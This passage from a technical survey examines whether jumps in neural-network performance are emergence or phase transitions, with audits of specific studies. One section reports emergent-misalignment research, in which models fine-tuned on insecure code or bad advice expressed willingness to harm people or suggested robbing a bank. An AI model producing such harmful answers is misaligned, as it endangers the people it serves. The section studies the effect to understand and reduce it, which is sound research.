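These experiments don't show that full pretraining has two outcomes, because all the runs for a given model started from the same pretrained lower layers, which already contained most of the model's knowledge. The group near zero hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split mostly reflects whether a run relearned the format rather than whether it acquired knowledge.

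*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from full pretraining runs of Pythia, an open family of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one test, models had to continue a repeated sequence. All the models with 160 million weights or more learned to do this, but some smaller ones had not by the end of training. The ability appeared at different training steps in different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models.

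Each change was abrupt and coincided with the formation of useful attention patterns. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of the most important heads from the checkpoint just after a change into the checkpoint just before it, and the earlier model gained most of the ability. Many of their tests used a single prompt, so they show precisely when the change happened but define the ability narrowly.

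### Whether two groups are two phases

Two peaks in a histogram are also a signature of a first-order transition, at which two phases have equal free energy. But a histogram across seeds shows only where separate runs ended. It can have two peaks whenever training has two possible outcomes and the random start determines which one a run reaches, even if one outcome is much more favourable than the other. Gibson and colleagues' networks split in this way at 94 Markov chains because two circuits compete early in training.

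Coexistence in the physicist's sense also requires that a system in one phase can reach the other, given enough time or noise, and that the share of systems in each phase then depends on the free energies and not on where the systems started. Zhao and colleagues' histograms of finished networks can't establish either point.

Limited training time is another possible explanation. If each run acquires an ability after a random wait, and the wait is shorter on average in larger models, then stopping every run at the same step leaves some runs with the ability and others without it. The share of runs with the ability rises smoothly with model size, and longer training would make the rise occur at smaller sizes. Baherwani and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. It is less convincing for the addition and counting networks, which Zhao and colleagues trained to convergence on the training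 task.

How the overlap changes with size could help settle the question. At a first-order transition, the range over which both phases are common narrows as the system grows. In the addition task, some networks still failed at the largest sizes. But network size is already the variable on the horizontal axis, so the experiment has no separate series of larger systems that could show whether the range narrows.

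### What could grow when size is the axis

The number of weights can't be both the control parameter and the quantity that goes to infinity. A plot of score against model size is more like measurements of magnets of different sizes, all at the same temperature.

One solution is to increase the task size along with the model size and use their ratio as the control parameter. The jamming line already uses such a ratio for random data, the number of weights per training example. In the biography experiments of Gu and colleagues, the ratio could be the model's storage capacity divided by the number of facts to learn. Researchers could then repeatedly double both quantities at each ratio and see whether the rise in recall keeps narrowing or settles at a fixed width. Berti and colleagues note that this change with model size also appears in validation loss, which makes it a better candidate than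 a jump seen only in exact-match scores.

Answer length is a less promising choice for the quantity that grows. In Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, the rise doesn't get narrower as answers get longer, so even infinitely long answers would not produce a transition.

The choice of order parameter also matters. A benchmark score averages over questions that may become solvable at different model sizes, so it could rise gradually even if every question had its own sharp threshold. The strength of an attention pattern is closer to what physicists measure because it describes the state of one network. The share of successful seeds is another option, but it describes a collection of networks, and it could have a sharp threshold in the limit even though each network either succeeds or fails.

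### Whether large models' abilities can be forecast

Wei and colleagues' statement about unpredictability is specifically about extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) shows how another measurement can succeed where that method fails.

Delphi is a series of open models trained with 12 amounts of computation, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs got 0.5 to 2% right, and the largest got 25.9%. Wei and colleagues call this kind of curve emergent.

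To measure progress below that level, van Adrichem and colleagues gave the models hints. In the most accurate version, a stronger model with access to a worked solution helped to choose each token. The hint level H controls how much weight its scores receive. Even small models then got some problems right, and accuracy rose smoothly with H. The researchers fitted one formula to all the sizes and hint levels:

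accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

Here C is the logarithm of training computation, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the other constants come from the fit. F is the level at which weak models' scores stay flat. Because C and H enter as a weighted sum, a given increase in the hint has the same effect as multiplying computation by a fixed factor. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

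When they fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, it predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The results suggest that small models were improving before the improvement was visible in their ordinary scores.

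The method is a limited guide to the most capable models. It needs test questions with worked solutions, and its formula assumes that the smooth relationship continues at larger sizes. Delphi's largest model used about a third as much training computation as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Van Adrichem and colleagues also note that few open model families follow one training recipe, which makes it hard to separate errors in the method from differences between models.

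In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the high end of the scores attainable with a given amount of pretraining computation, using about 7,000 checkpoints from 2022 to 2026. Estimates fitted to earlier models held up well for later ones on four of six benchmarks. In mathematics, the attainable score at a given amount of computation kept rising, so computation alone wasn't enough to forecast it.

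Berti and colleagues describe another survey, in which Sun and Wang compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones and found no sharp transition on any of the 12. But pooling so many model families tends to hide jumps, because if each family improved suddenly at a different size, the combined curve would still be gradual.

Forecasts for individual tasks are less dependable. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. In their own experiments, they found that small models are harder to tune, which is one source of error. At 4 million weights, only 7.9% of the hyperparameter settings they tried came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could estimate the scaling law for loss reliably with 256 settings per size, but not with 16. Poor tuning makes small models look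 weaker than they could be, which can exaggerate a gain with scale.

Variation between random seeds adds to the forecasting error. Van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average of 3.3 points when they used several seeds for most of the Delphi models, but by 10.2 points when they used only the original seed at each size. Developers can rarely afford to train more than one model at the largest size. If the results at that size fall into two groups, developers cannot tell from even a perfect forecast of the average which group their model will be in.

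## What emergence means in machine learning

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Other researchers use the word for large-scale order in matter, for abilities that form abruptly during training, and for behaviour that nobody trained a model to show. A result can satisfy one of these definitions but not the others.

### What each definition requires

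In physics, emergence usually means collective behaviour that needs its own description. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued that the laws of individual particles are not enough to reconstruct the behaviour of large collections, because new properties appear at each level of complexity. He explained this through broken symmetry. For example, the laws that govern atoms are the same at every point in space, but the atoms of a crystal occupy a lattice of fixed positions, which makes the whole crystal rigid. A researcher who uses "emergent" in this sense has to identify the large-scale variables and show that they follow their own laws.

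In 1982 John Hopfield applied the idea to memory. His network has N units, each with a value of +1 or −1. It stores a pattern by strengthening the connections between units that have the same value in it. To recall the pattern, each unit adds up its weighted inputs from the other units and takes the sign of the total. Suppose the network has stored one pattern and starts with 80% of its units correct. The overlap, which is the fraction of correct units minus the fraction of incorrect ones, is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Because the overlap is positive, every unit's total has the right sign, and one round of updates corrects the remaining 20%. With P stored patterns, the other patterns add noise of about √(P/N), and recall fails when P exceeds about 0.14N, or 140 patterns for 1,000 units. Error correction is a property of the whole network, and the overlap measures its progress.

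In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) proposes the weaker requirement that the whole have a property its parts lack. Almost any ability of a neural network qualifies; for example, a network can translate a sentence, but no single artificial neuron can. Mass doesn't qualify, because a system's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts.

Wei and colleagues also give a general definition of emergence, adapted from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which quantitative changes in a system produce qualitative changes in its behaviour. Applying this definition requires a quantity that increased and a reason to call the resulting behaviour different in kind. The quantity can be model size, data or training time, and the behaviour can change slowly.

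Their narrower definition, based on model size, requires a family of models of different sizes, a test, and a cut-off score that counts as having the ability. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects that if engineers had built only large models, nobody could call any ability emergent by this definition, though the abilities would still need explaining. Du and colleagues avoid part of this problem by replacing size with pretraining loss.

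Wei and colleagues add that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating" from smaller models. But an ability that is absent in smaller models may still be predictable, because another measurement may show progress before the test scores do, as the hints did for school mathematics. An ability is only ever unpredictable relative to a forecasting method, and a better method may predict it. McKenzie separates three kinds of prediction, any of which can fail without the others failing: deducing a property from the parts, anticipating it before anyone observes it, and following a chaotic system through time.

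Some authors call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it. To check this, a researcher has to know what the training data contain and decide what counts as explicit. Next-token prediction rewards any skill that helps predict text, so on a loose reading nearly every ability of a pretrained language model is emergent. On a strict reading few are, because the training text contains examples of most tasks.

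Finally, an ability may be called emergent because it appears suddenly during training. Aoyama and colleagues say they use "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" interchangeably. Detecting this kind of emergence requires frequent checkpoints from one run and implies nothing about models of other sizes.

### The demand for a simpler description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that machine learning researchers have lost the main part of what physicists mean by emergence. They say emergence requires at least a description with far fewer variables that still predicts what the system will do. Describing a gram of water molecule by molecule takes about 2 × 10²³ numbers, six for the position and momentum of each molecule. Fluid dynamics replaces them with bulk quantities such as density and pressure. These quantities "screen off"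 the molecules, which means that once you know them, also knowing where each molecule is adds almost nothing to your prediction of the flow. The change to a simpler description doesn't have to be abrupt.

They list five conditions and say that emergence typically involves at least some of them:

- **Scaling:** adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** a rapid or discontinuous change produces such an organisation.
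- **Compression:** the system uses compressed internal representations.
- **Novel bases:** the system finds a small set of elements from which it can build up its data.
- **Generalization:** capabilities from one task help with different tasks.

The list is looser than the minimum requirement, because a model could meet the generalization condition on a benchmark even if no one has found a simpler description of how it works.

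Krakauer and colleagues set a higher standard of evidence for emergence in trained systems than in matter. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals, simple and nearly identical parts produce complex structure. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains and language models, much of the structure comes from a complex environment. Training adjusts every weight individually, so an impressive ability may only reflect what the training put in. External behaviour is therefore not enough to show emergence, and researchers have to find the simpler description inside the network.

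#### Their verdict on the usual evidence

Krakauer and colleagues don't accept a jump in benchmark scores as sufficient evidence of emergence. They point out that a program may fail until someone adds its final loop, and nobody calls its sudden success emergent. They also contrast temperature, a single number, with "scale", which can stand for billions of interdependent weights and a vast body of text. The second objection is weaker, because an experimenter can change the number of weights while keeping the data and training method fixed.

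They also reject double descent as evidence, because it occurs in linear regression too. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In that work, the statistics of a network's learned features change form at the peak of double descent, which suggests an internal reorganisation.

Krakauer and colleagues ask researchers to rule out memorised examples and shortcuts as explanations for abilities that nobody trained for. They consider internal "world models" the most interesting evidence. A transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. But another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves. They conclude that the case for emergence in language models is incomplete.

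#### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A capability is success at a particular kind of task. They define intelligence as the use of a few compact ideas to solve many problems quickly and with little energy. A calculator has many capabilities but can't adapt its method for square roots to a new purpose, whereas a physicist can reuse the inverse-square law for gravity, electric forces and sound.

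Krakauer and colleagues argue that language models show emergent capability at best, partly because people can learn from an explanation. Monkeys and humans can both learn a hidden rule by trial and error, but a human who is told the rule in a sentence can form the same pattern of brain activity within minutes. They write that nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. However, an instruction in a prompt can immediately change how a model handles a task without changing its weights. Whether that counts depends on whether the new organisation has to last beyond the prompt. Higher benchmark scores can't settle the question, because this definition of intelligence includes how efficiently a system solves problems as well as which ones it can solve.

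### Replies and alternatives

Havlík argues that the abilities of deep networks are emergent because they arise from non-linear interactions among many simple units and cannot be deduced from the behaviour of single neurons. He compares this with the philosopher Mark Bedau's "weak emergence", in which a system's large-scale state can be derived only by simulating it. To show how sensitive networks are, he cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have as much effect as choosing all the weights again at random. He holds that suddenness, scale and surprise often accompany emergence but do not define it.

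This account has two weaknesses. It makes almost every ability of every non-linear network emergent, even those that improve smoothly, so it can't help identify unusual cases. Behaviour can also be predictable when weights are sensitive. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models with three different seeds at each of six settings, induction heads formed at nearly the same point under every seed.

Sheng Lu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that apparently emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. Havlík replies that examples in a prompt are just another input, which the network still has to process. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because in-context learning can explain why many test scores rise together and still need its own explanation in terms of the network's internal organisation.

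Berti and colleagues adopt the standard of Krakauer and colleagues and turn it into three checks: whether a simple internal circuit tracks the ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether researchers can predict the behaviour from the circuit without knowing the individual weights. No one has run these checks on most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

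### Three cases

| Definition | Induction heads | Multi-digit addition | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective behaviour with a simpler description | Yes, in small models | Test scores can't show this | Partly |
| Qualitative change from a quantitative one | Yes, with more training | Yes, for complete answers | Partly, since the content of the data matters |
| Absent in small models, present in large ones | No, given at least two layers | Yes, in GPT-3 | Disputed |
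| Unpredictable from smaller models | No | Only from exact-match scores | Not established |
| Not explicitly trained for | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Sudden during training | Yes | A plot against size can't show this | In at least one run |

#### Induction heads

Induction heads come closest to emergence in Anderson's sense. A simple copying rule describes their behaviour without reference to any weights, and the three-number model of Muşat and colleagues describes how they form. In small attention-only models they also pass the intervention check, because removing them removes the ability.

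Induction heads don't count as emergent under the definition based on model size, because size has little effect on when they form in models with at least two layers. The training objective doesn't specify copying, but copying helps a model predict ordinary text because pairs of words often repeat. When Aoyama and colleagues cut the context to 16 tokens or fewer, which leaves little room for repetition, no induction heads formed.

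#### Multi-digit addition

In GPT-3, addition and subtraction count as emergent at 13 billion weights for three-digit numbers and at 175 billion for four or five digits. These sizes are not fixed by the arithmetic alone, since Wei and colleagues also report that learning to write out intermediate steps helped a model of only 40 million weights with eight-digit addition.

Scores on three-digit addition can't show whether a model has found a simpler description of the task. A model could in principle get a perfect score by memorising the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. It could also get one by using column addition, which needs only 200 cases, one for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. With six-digit numbers, the model would have to memorise 810 billion sums, while column addition would still need only 200 cases. Success on longer numbers is therefore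 better evidence of a compact method, and finding a representation of the carry inside the network would be stronger evidence still.

#### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also expressed a willingness to harm people when answering unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives another example, in which a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank.

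"Emergent" here mainly means that the harmful behaviour spreads far beyond the training examples. To show this, researchers must separate the new behaviour from what the model already did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures the change from the original model and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless control.

Papers disagree about whether the effect depends on model size. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model scales. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion weights, showed a significant difference between the two kinds of training under both seeds. They suggest a threshold above 200 billion weights, but they tested no open model between 120 and 235 billion. The threshold also seems to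 depend on the training data. They cite work in which a model with 32 billion weights showed no effect after training on insecure code but gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data.

In most affected runs, the models had learned at least 90% of the coding task before a significant difference appeared. In one run of the largest model, alignment stayed close to the control's until step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply. The timing in other runs is weaker evidence of a sudden change, because a difference that grows smoothly also becomes statistically significant at some checkpoint.

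The outcome appears to be partly predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. This differs from making predictions by extrapolating across model sizes.

OpenAI also found a candidate for a simpler description, a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that became more active in misaligned models. Pushing the original model along this direction produced misaligned answers, and pushing fine-tuned models the other way reduced them. The description is incomplete, because pushing them the other way almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well in one trained on bad legal information. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a reason the behaviour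 spreads. They isolated one representation of general misalignment and another limited to the training topic, and found that the general one had a lower loss and was more robust to disturbances.

These results support a simpler description of the behaviour, but not the claim that a new organisation has formed. The direction OpenAI found also activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, so fine-tuning probably strengthens something the model already had. Schreiber and Goldstein similarly interpret the effect as an erosion of existing alignment, because models that started out better aligned deteriorated more.

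### Suddenness, prediction and phase transitions

A sudden change can be predictable. Water boils abruptly, but anyone who knows the pressure can look up its boiling point. Engineers can use Aoyama and colleagues' formula to estimate, before a training run begins, when induction heads will form.

An unpredictable change can also be gradual. The weather changes smoothly, but small errors in today's measurements grow until a forecast of the temperature a month from now is useless. Accuracy can also rise smoothly with model size and still be hard to predict. Suppose the loss per token is 2.4 nats for the smallest model and halves each time model size doubles. By Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, the accuracy on five-token answers over seven successive sizes is 0.0006%, 0.25%, 5%, 22%, 47%, 69% and 83%. The two smallest models would probably both score zero on a test of 100 questions, so their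 scores would show no trend to extrapolate, even though the accuracy curve has no jump.

Emergence in Anderson's sense doesn't need a phase transition. In a small volume of gas that contains N molecules on average, the density fluctuates by about 1/√N, or 10% for 100 molecules and 0.1% for a million. Density therefore becomes a reliable variable gradually as N grows, without a threshold. McKenzie gives examples from solids, including some magnetic materials and glasses, in which a new state develops through a smooth crossover as the temperature falls.

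A phase transition is not enough for emergence either. McKenzie argues that liquid and gas differ only in degree, because water can also pass smoothly from one to the other. The same equations of fluid dynamics describe both, with different values for density and viscosity. McKenzie elsewhere calls the wetness of water emergent, but by comparison with a single molecule, not with the gas. A network can also jump without any new kind of organisation. In the chain of three weights, the lowest point of the loss jumps as the penalty rises, but the same product of weights describes the network before and after.

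## How to test whether a jump is a phase transition

A steep curve can come from the scale of the plot, the scoring rule, a few unusual runs or a smooth equation. Seven tests, listed roughly in order of the effort they take, can rule out these explanations one at a time. Bi and colleagues designed their grokking study as a sequence of such tests, each of which the claim of a phase transition could fail.

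### Tests on the curve itself

The easiest test is to redraw the curve on a linear axis and replace any all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, such as the loss. If the jump disappears, it came from the axis or the scoring. Otherwise, the change is fast, but it may still be smooth.

Repeating the experiment with many seeds guards against being misled by a lucky run or by an average that no single run follows. The scatter between runs depends on what the seed changes. Bi and colleagues gave every seed the same training examples, so the scatter came from the training process alone. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the seed set both the starting weights and the training examples, which mixes two sources of variation. Even when runs fall into two clear groups, as in the addition and counting experiments, the groups need not be two phases.

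Finer sampling can rule out a jump that comes from wide gaps between measurements. Bi and colleagues first tested training fractions of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50 around the boundary, then tested again in steps of 0.01. Their estimate of the boundary moved from 0.390 to 0.418, and the spread between estimates from different pairs of sizes shrank from 0.057 to 0.019.

### Naming the order parameter first

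A researcher who measures enough quantities will probably find one that appears to jump. If each of 20 independent measurements has a 5% chance of showing an apparent jump, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Choosing the order parameter before looking at the results removes this problem.

Bi and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio of the variation in a network's internal activity along its five leading directions to the variation along all the others. The choice of five was partly arbitrary, so they also tried three, which led to the same conclusion, and ten, which gave a weaker separation.

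The apparent location of a transition can also depend on what is measured. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' grokking runs, the scatter in the total squared weights peaked at epoch 118, but test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145. At a true transition, such estimates should converge as the system grows.

### Enlarging the system

The size test separates a rounded transition from a crossover. Researchers often apply it with the Binder cumulant,

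U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the brackets are averages. For a magnet, U is 0 when m has a bell-shaped distribution around zero, and 2/3 when m always equals either +m₀ or −m₀. Multiplying m by a constant leaves U unchanged, so the size-dependent factor in front of the finite-size scaling formula cancels. If the formula holds, the curves of U for all sizes cross at the critical point.

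Some networks pass this test. In the linear model of *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, the curves for different matrix sizes cross at a single learning rate when the shape of the matrix and the number of examples per input dimension are held fixed. As the matrix grows, the overlap with the correct answer approaches the value predicted for an infinite matrix. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) reports a similar result for a memory network, whose recall fails more abruptly at a given ratio of patterns to units as the network grows.

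Other claims fail this test. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (Liu and Wang, 2025) treats two neurons as connected when their activity is strongly correlated. A large connected group formed within about the first 100 training steps, then shrank for the rest of training. Liu and Wang call this a second-order transition, but they also report that the effect "gradually diminishes for larger models", whereas a phase transition should sharpen as the system grows. Their evidence of divergence is that the size of the largest group grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but this is also true at the end of training, so it doesn't single out the transition.

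The grokking result of Bi and colleagues lies in between. They varied the modulus p, their size variable, from 53 to 397 while keeping the network the same, and the Binder curves crossed near a common training fraction. They then fitted the peak in the scatter between seeds with two formulas, a power of p and the levelling curve A(1 − e^(−bp)). The power law fitted much better, but this levelling curve can never grow faster than in proportion to p. It therefore fits worse whenever the peak grows faster than that over the tested range, even if the peak would level off at larger p. They also warn that the fixed network's capacity could become the limiting factor at much larger moduli.

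### Sweeping in both directions

A lasting difference between upward and downward sweeps of the control parameter within one run is evidence of metastable states. But sweeping at a single speed isn't enough to show this, because slow relaxation also makes the network lag behind the parameter.

Slowing the sweep of the penalty helps distinguish a continuous transition from a first-order one. The chain of two weights has a continuous transition. Suppose that noise keeps the product s from falling below 10⁻⁶, and that the penalty decreases by 0.001 per time unit. The product then climbs back to 0.001 only when the penalty is about 0.08 below its critical value. With a sweep 100 times slower, this lag shrinks to about 0.008. At a first-order transition with little noise, the gap between the upward and downward sweeps would instead settle at the width of the metastable range as the sweeps slowed.

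### Training longer

If a boundary keeps moving as training continues, its position depends on when the researcher stopped. Whether it appears to move can also depend on what is measured. Raventós and colleagues measured how far networks above their task-diversity threshold were from ridge regression, and this distance shrank with longer training. In an eight-dimensional regression task, Wurgaft and colleagues also measured the distance to the memorizing formula. Networks above the threshold approached both formulas over 100,000 steps, but their relative position kept shifting towards memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues expect memorizing to prevail eventually at every number of tasks they examined. The limit on memorizing that Gibson and colleagues propose for Markov chains would be an exception.

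### First audit: words in a small language model

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, by Noah Hong and Tao Hong, describes a jump in the words a model writes during training. The model has 3.6 million weights and predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Hong and Hong trained it for 600 steps with each of five seeds and generated 30,000 characters at each checkpoint. They counted a word as correct if it occurs in the training text. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of correct words was rising quickly from about 1.5 characters toward 2.5, and the number of different incorrect words was near its peak, while the loss curves stayed smooth.

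Hong and Hong's main evidence comes from counting the correct words in each stretch of 21 words. They divide the variance of this count by its mean to get the index of dispersion, which is 1 for a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare independent events. The index for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while the index for incorrect words started well below 1 and ended near it. They interpret this exchange as a reorganisation of how the model forms words.

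The exchange follows from arithmetic alone. Each extra correct word in a stretch of 21 means one fewer incorrect word, so the two counts have the same variance. The rarer kind of word has the smaller mean and therefore the larger index. If each word is correct independently with probability p, the index is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises smoothly from 0.1 to 0.9, the index for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the index for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Hong and Hong's other main measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the whole distribution of counts with a Poisson distribution, but in this case it also depends only on p and so adds no independent evidence.

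A smooth rise in p doesn't explain why, around steps 230 to 250, the index for correct words briefly moved back towards 1 while the divergence peaked. Stretches of text that differ in quality, such as one in which the model repeats the same error, could have caused both by raising the variance.

Hong and Hong also interpret the temporary increase in errors as the crossing of a barrier, as at a first-order transition. But two smooth trends, longer strings and improving accuracy, can also produce a peak. With 65 characters, there are 65 possible one-character strings and 4,225 two-character strings, so a model that starts to write longer strings can make more kinds of mistake until its accuracy improves enough to offset this.

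Hong and Hong's results support a rapid change during training, but not a phase transition in the strict sense, because they tested only one model on one text. They list finite-size scaling and other model sizes as future work.

### Second audit: phases caused by dropout

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) come closer to the physicist's method in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*. They used dropout, which silences each hidden neuron at random with a set probability. Engineers normally use dropout only during training, but Pan and colleagues also applied it when testing the trained networks, and varied the two rates separately. They trained the networks to recognise handwritten digits, using 10,000 to 60,000 images. They did 20 runs at each setting and used 100 random dropout patterns for each trained network.

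Pan and colleagues describe the test loss as N^α, where N is the number of training images, and use the sign of α to define three phases. In the "eumentia" phase, α is negative, so more data helps. In the "dementia" phase, α is positive, so more data makes the loss worse. In the "amentia" phase, strong dropout during training prevents learning, and α is close to zero. With a training dropout rate of 0.1, the loss curves for all six dataset sizes cross at a testing dropout rate of about 0.60. They regard this crossing as strong evidence of a phase transition between eumentia and dementia.

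#### Two scaling forms that fit equally well

To classify the transition, they treat N as the system size and rescale the distance between the testing rate p and its critical value p_c in two ways. The first multiplies the distance by (ln N)^(1/σ), as at a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition, where the correlation length grows faster than any power law. The second multiplies it by N^(1/ν), as at an ordinary continuous transition. If one of these forms is right, it should merge the six curves into one.

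The table shows the mismatch that remains after each rescaling, as a reduced chi-squared. A value near 1 would mean the mismatch is no larger than the measurement error.

| Training dropout rate | BKT-like form | Power-law form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| 0.2 | 115 | 114 |
| 0.3 | 184 | 185 |
| 0.4 | 106 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 188 | 181 |

Pan and colleagues state that the BKT-like form is better on average, but these values average 124 for the BKT-like form and 123 for the power law. Both forms also fit poorly, with a typical mismatch of about five times the measurement error even at a rate of 0.1.

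The range of dataset sizes is too small to distinguish between the two forms. With the exponents fitted at a rate of 0.1, going from 10,000 to 60,000 images stretches the horizontal axis by 25% under either form. At 30,000 images, the two stretches differ by only about half a per cent. With 100 million images, the axis would be 2.4 times as long under one form and 3.1 times as long under the other.

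#### A smooth explanation of the crossing

The crossing doesn't require a diverging correlation length. Suppose that the loss is cN^α and that α rises smoothly through zero at p_c. All the curves then cross at p_c, because N⁰ is 1 for every N. Near the crossing, α is roughly k(p − p_c) for some constant k, so the loss is

c exp(k(p − p_c) ln N).

This is the BKT-like form with σ = 1, and the fitted values of σ range from 0.8 to 1.1. Over a narrow range of N, it also resembles the power-law form with ν close to ln N. Here ln N is between 9 and 11, and the fitted values of ν range from 8 to 11. Pan and colleagues take the large ν as support for a BKT-like transition, but a smoothly changing exponent would also produce one.

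Under this explanation, the curves would still become infinitely steep if the power laws continued forever. The power laws are unlikely to do so in a network of fixed width, because dropout during testing probably causes some errors that no amount of data can remove. The accuracy curves, unlike the loss curves, have no clear critical point.

#### Results of the tests

| Test | Words in a small model | Dropout phases |
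|---|---|---|
| Linear axis and continuous measure | Linear axis, but each word is either right or wrong | Passed, using the loss |
| Many seeds | Five | 20 at each setting |
| Finer sampling | None reported | None reported |
| Order parameter named first | Several measures, with no stated prediction | No stated prediction, though the loss is a standard measure |
| Larger systems | Not tried | Sixfold range of dataset sizes, plus several widths and depths without a scaling fit |
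| Sweep in both directions | Impossible for training time | Not tried for training dropout, and uninformative for testing dropout |
| Longer training | Would not move an event in the middle of a run | Not tried |

Hysteresis can't occur when only the testing rate changes, because the weights are fixed and every test draws new dropout patterns. A larger dataset also means more gradient steps per epoch, which may make networks more confident and so increase the penalty for their errors under dropout. Training for more steps on the same data would be a useful test of the dementia phase, because it would separate the effect of more steps from that of more data.

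### Conclusions that do not carry over

#### From a jump during training to an equilibrium transition

Chen, Wang and colleagues treat the training epoch as an inverse temperature and weight decay as a magnetic field. They trained 30 networks on addition modulo 97 and estimated five critical exponents directly from averages and scatter across runs. They also estimated the exponents with the renormalization group, a method from physics that repeatedly merges neighbouring parts of a system, in this case pairs of neurons. The two sets of estimates agree to within 10%.

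This agreement is weaker than it looks. Three of the direct fits each cover only about a threefold range of distances from the assumed transition at epoch 145. The fit for the order parameter starts at epoch 180, by which time every run had reached or nearly reached 99% test accuracy. Chen, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a set of runs with different seeds isn't a system in thermal equilibrium, and they call their thermodynamic terms effective descriptions.

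Elliott and colleagues point out that a different prior can remove or delay a Bayesian transition. Changing the prior need not change the training run, because ordinary gradient descent from given starting weights doesn't use the prior unless someone adds it to the loss.

#### From samples seen to dataset size

In single-pass training, the network sees each example once, so the number of samples processed equals the dataset size. When the network reuses data, it processes more samples than the dataset contains. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) examines tasks in which the answer depends on one hidden direction. For some of these tasks, a network that reuses its batch begins to align with the direction after two steps, while a network that gets fresh data needs more steps as the input dimension grows.

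The number of different examples required can also change. For a quadratic task of this kind, *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) states that single-pass training needs about d log d examples, more than full-batch training needs. The required number of samples per dimension therefore doubles between d = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000. Single-pass training would not have a threshold at a fixed number of samples per dimension, like the one Montanari and Wang found for full-batch training.

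*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) finds that, in a linear regression model, repeated examples are as good as new ones for up to about N^(a/b − 1) passes over the data, where N is the dataset size. Here a and b describe how quickly the inputs and the target, respectively, shrink across successive directions. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, the limit is about 10 passes for 1,000 examples and 100 passes for a million.

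#### From a jump with scale to a jump during training

A jump in performance between finished models doesn't show how any one of them learned. If a small model climbs steadily to 5% accuracy during training and a large one climbs steadily to 80%, a plot of final accuracy against size has a jump even though both models improved gradually.

A change in behaviour during training also does not imply a threshold in model size, because models of every size may go through the same change. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and found that behaviour changed in much the same way over pretraining at every size.

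#### From a drawn boundary to a singularity

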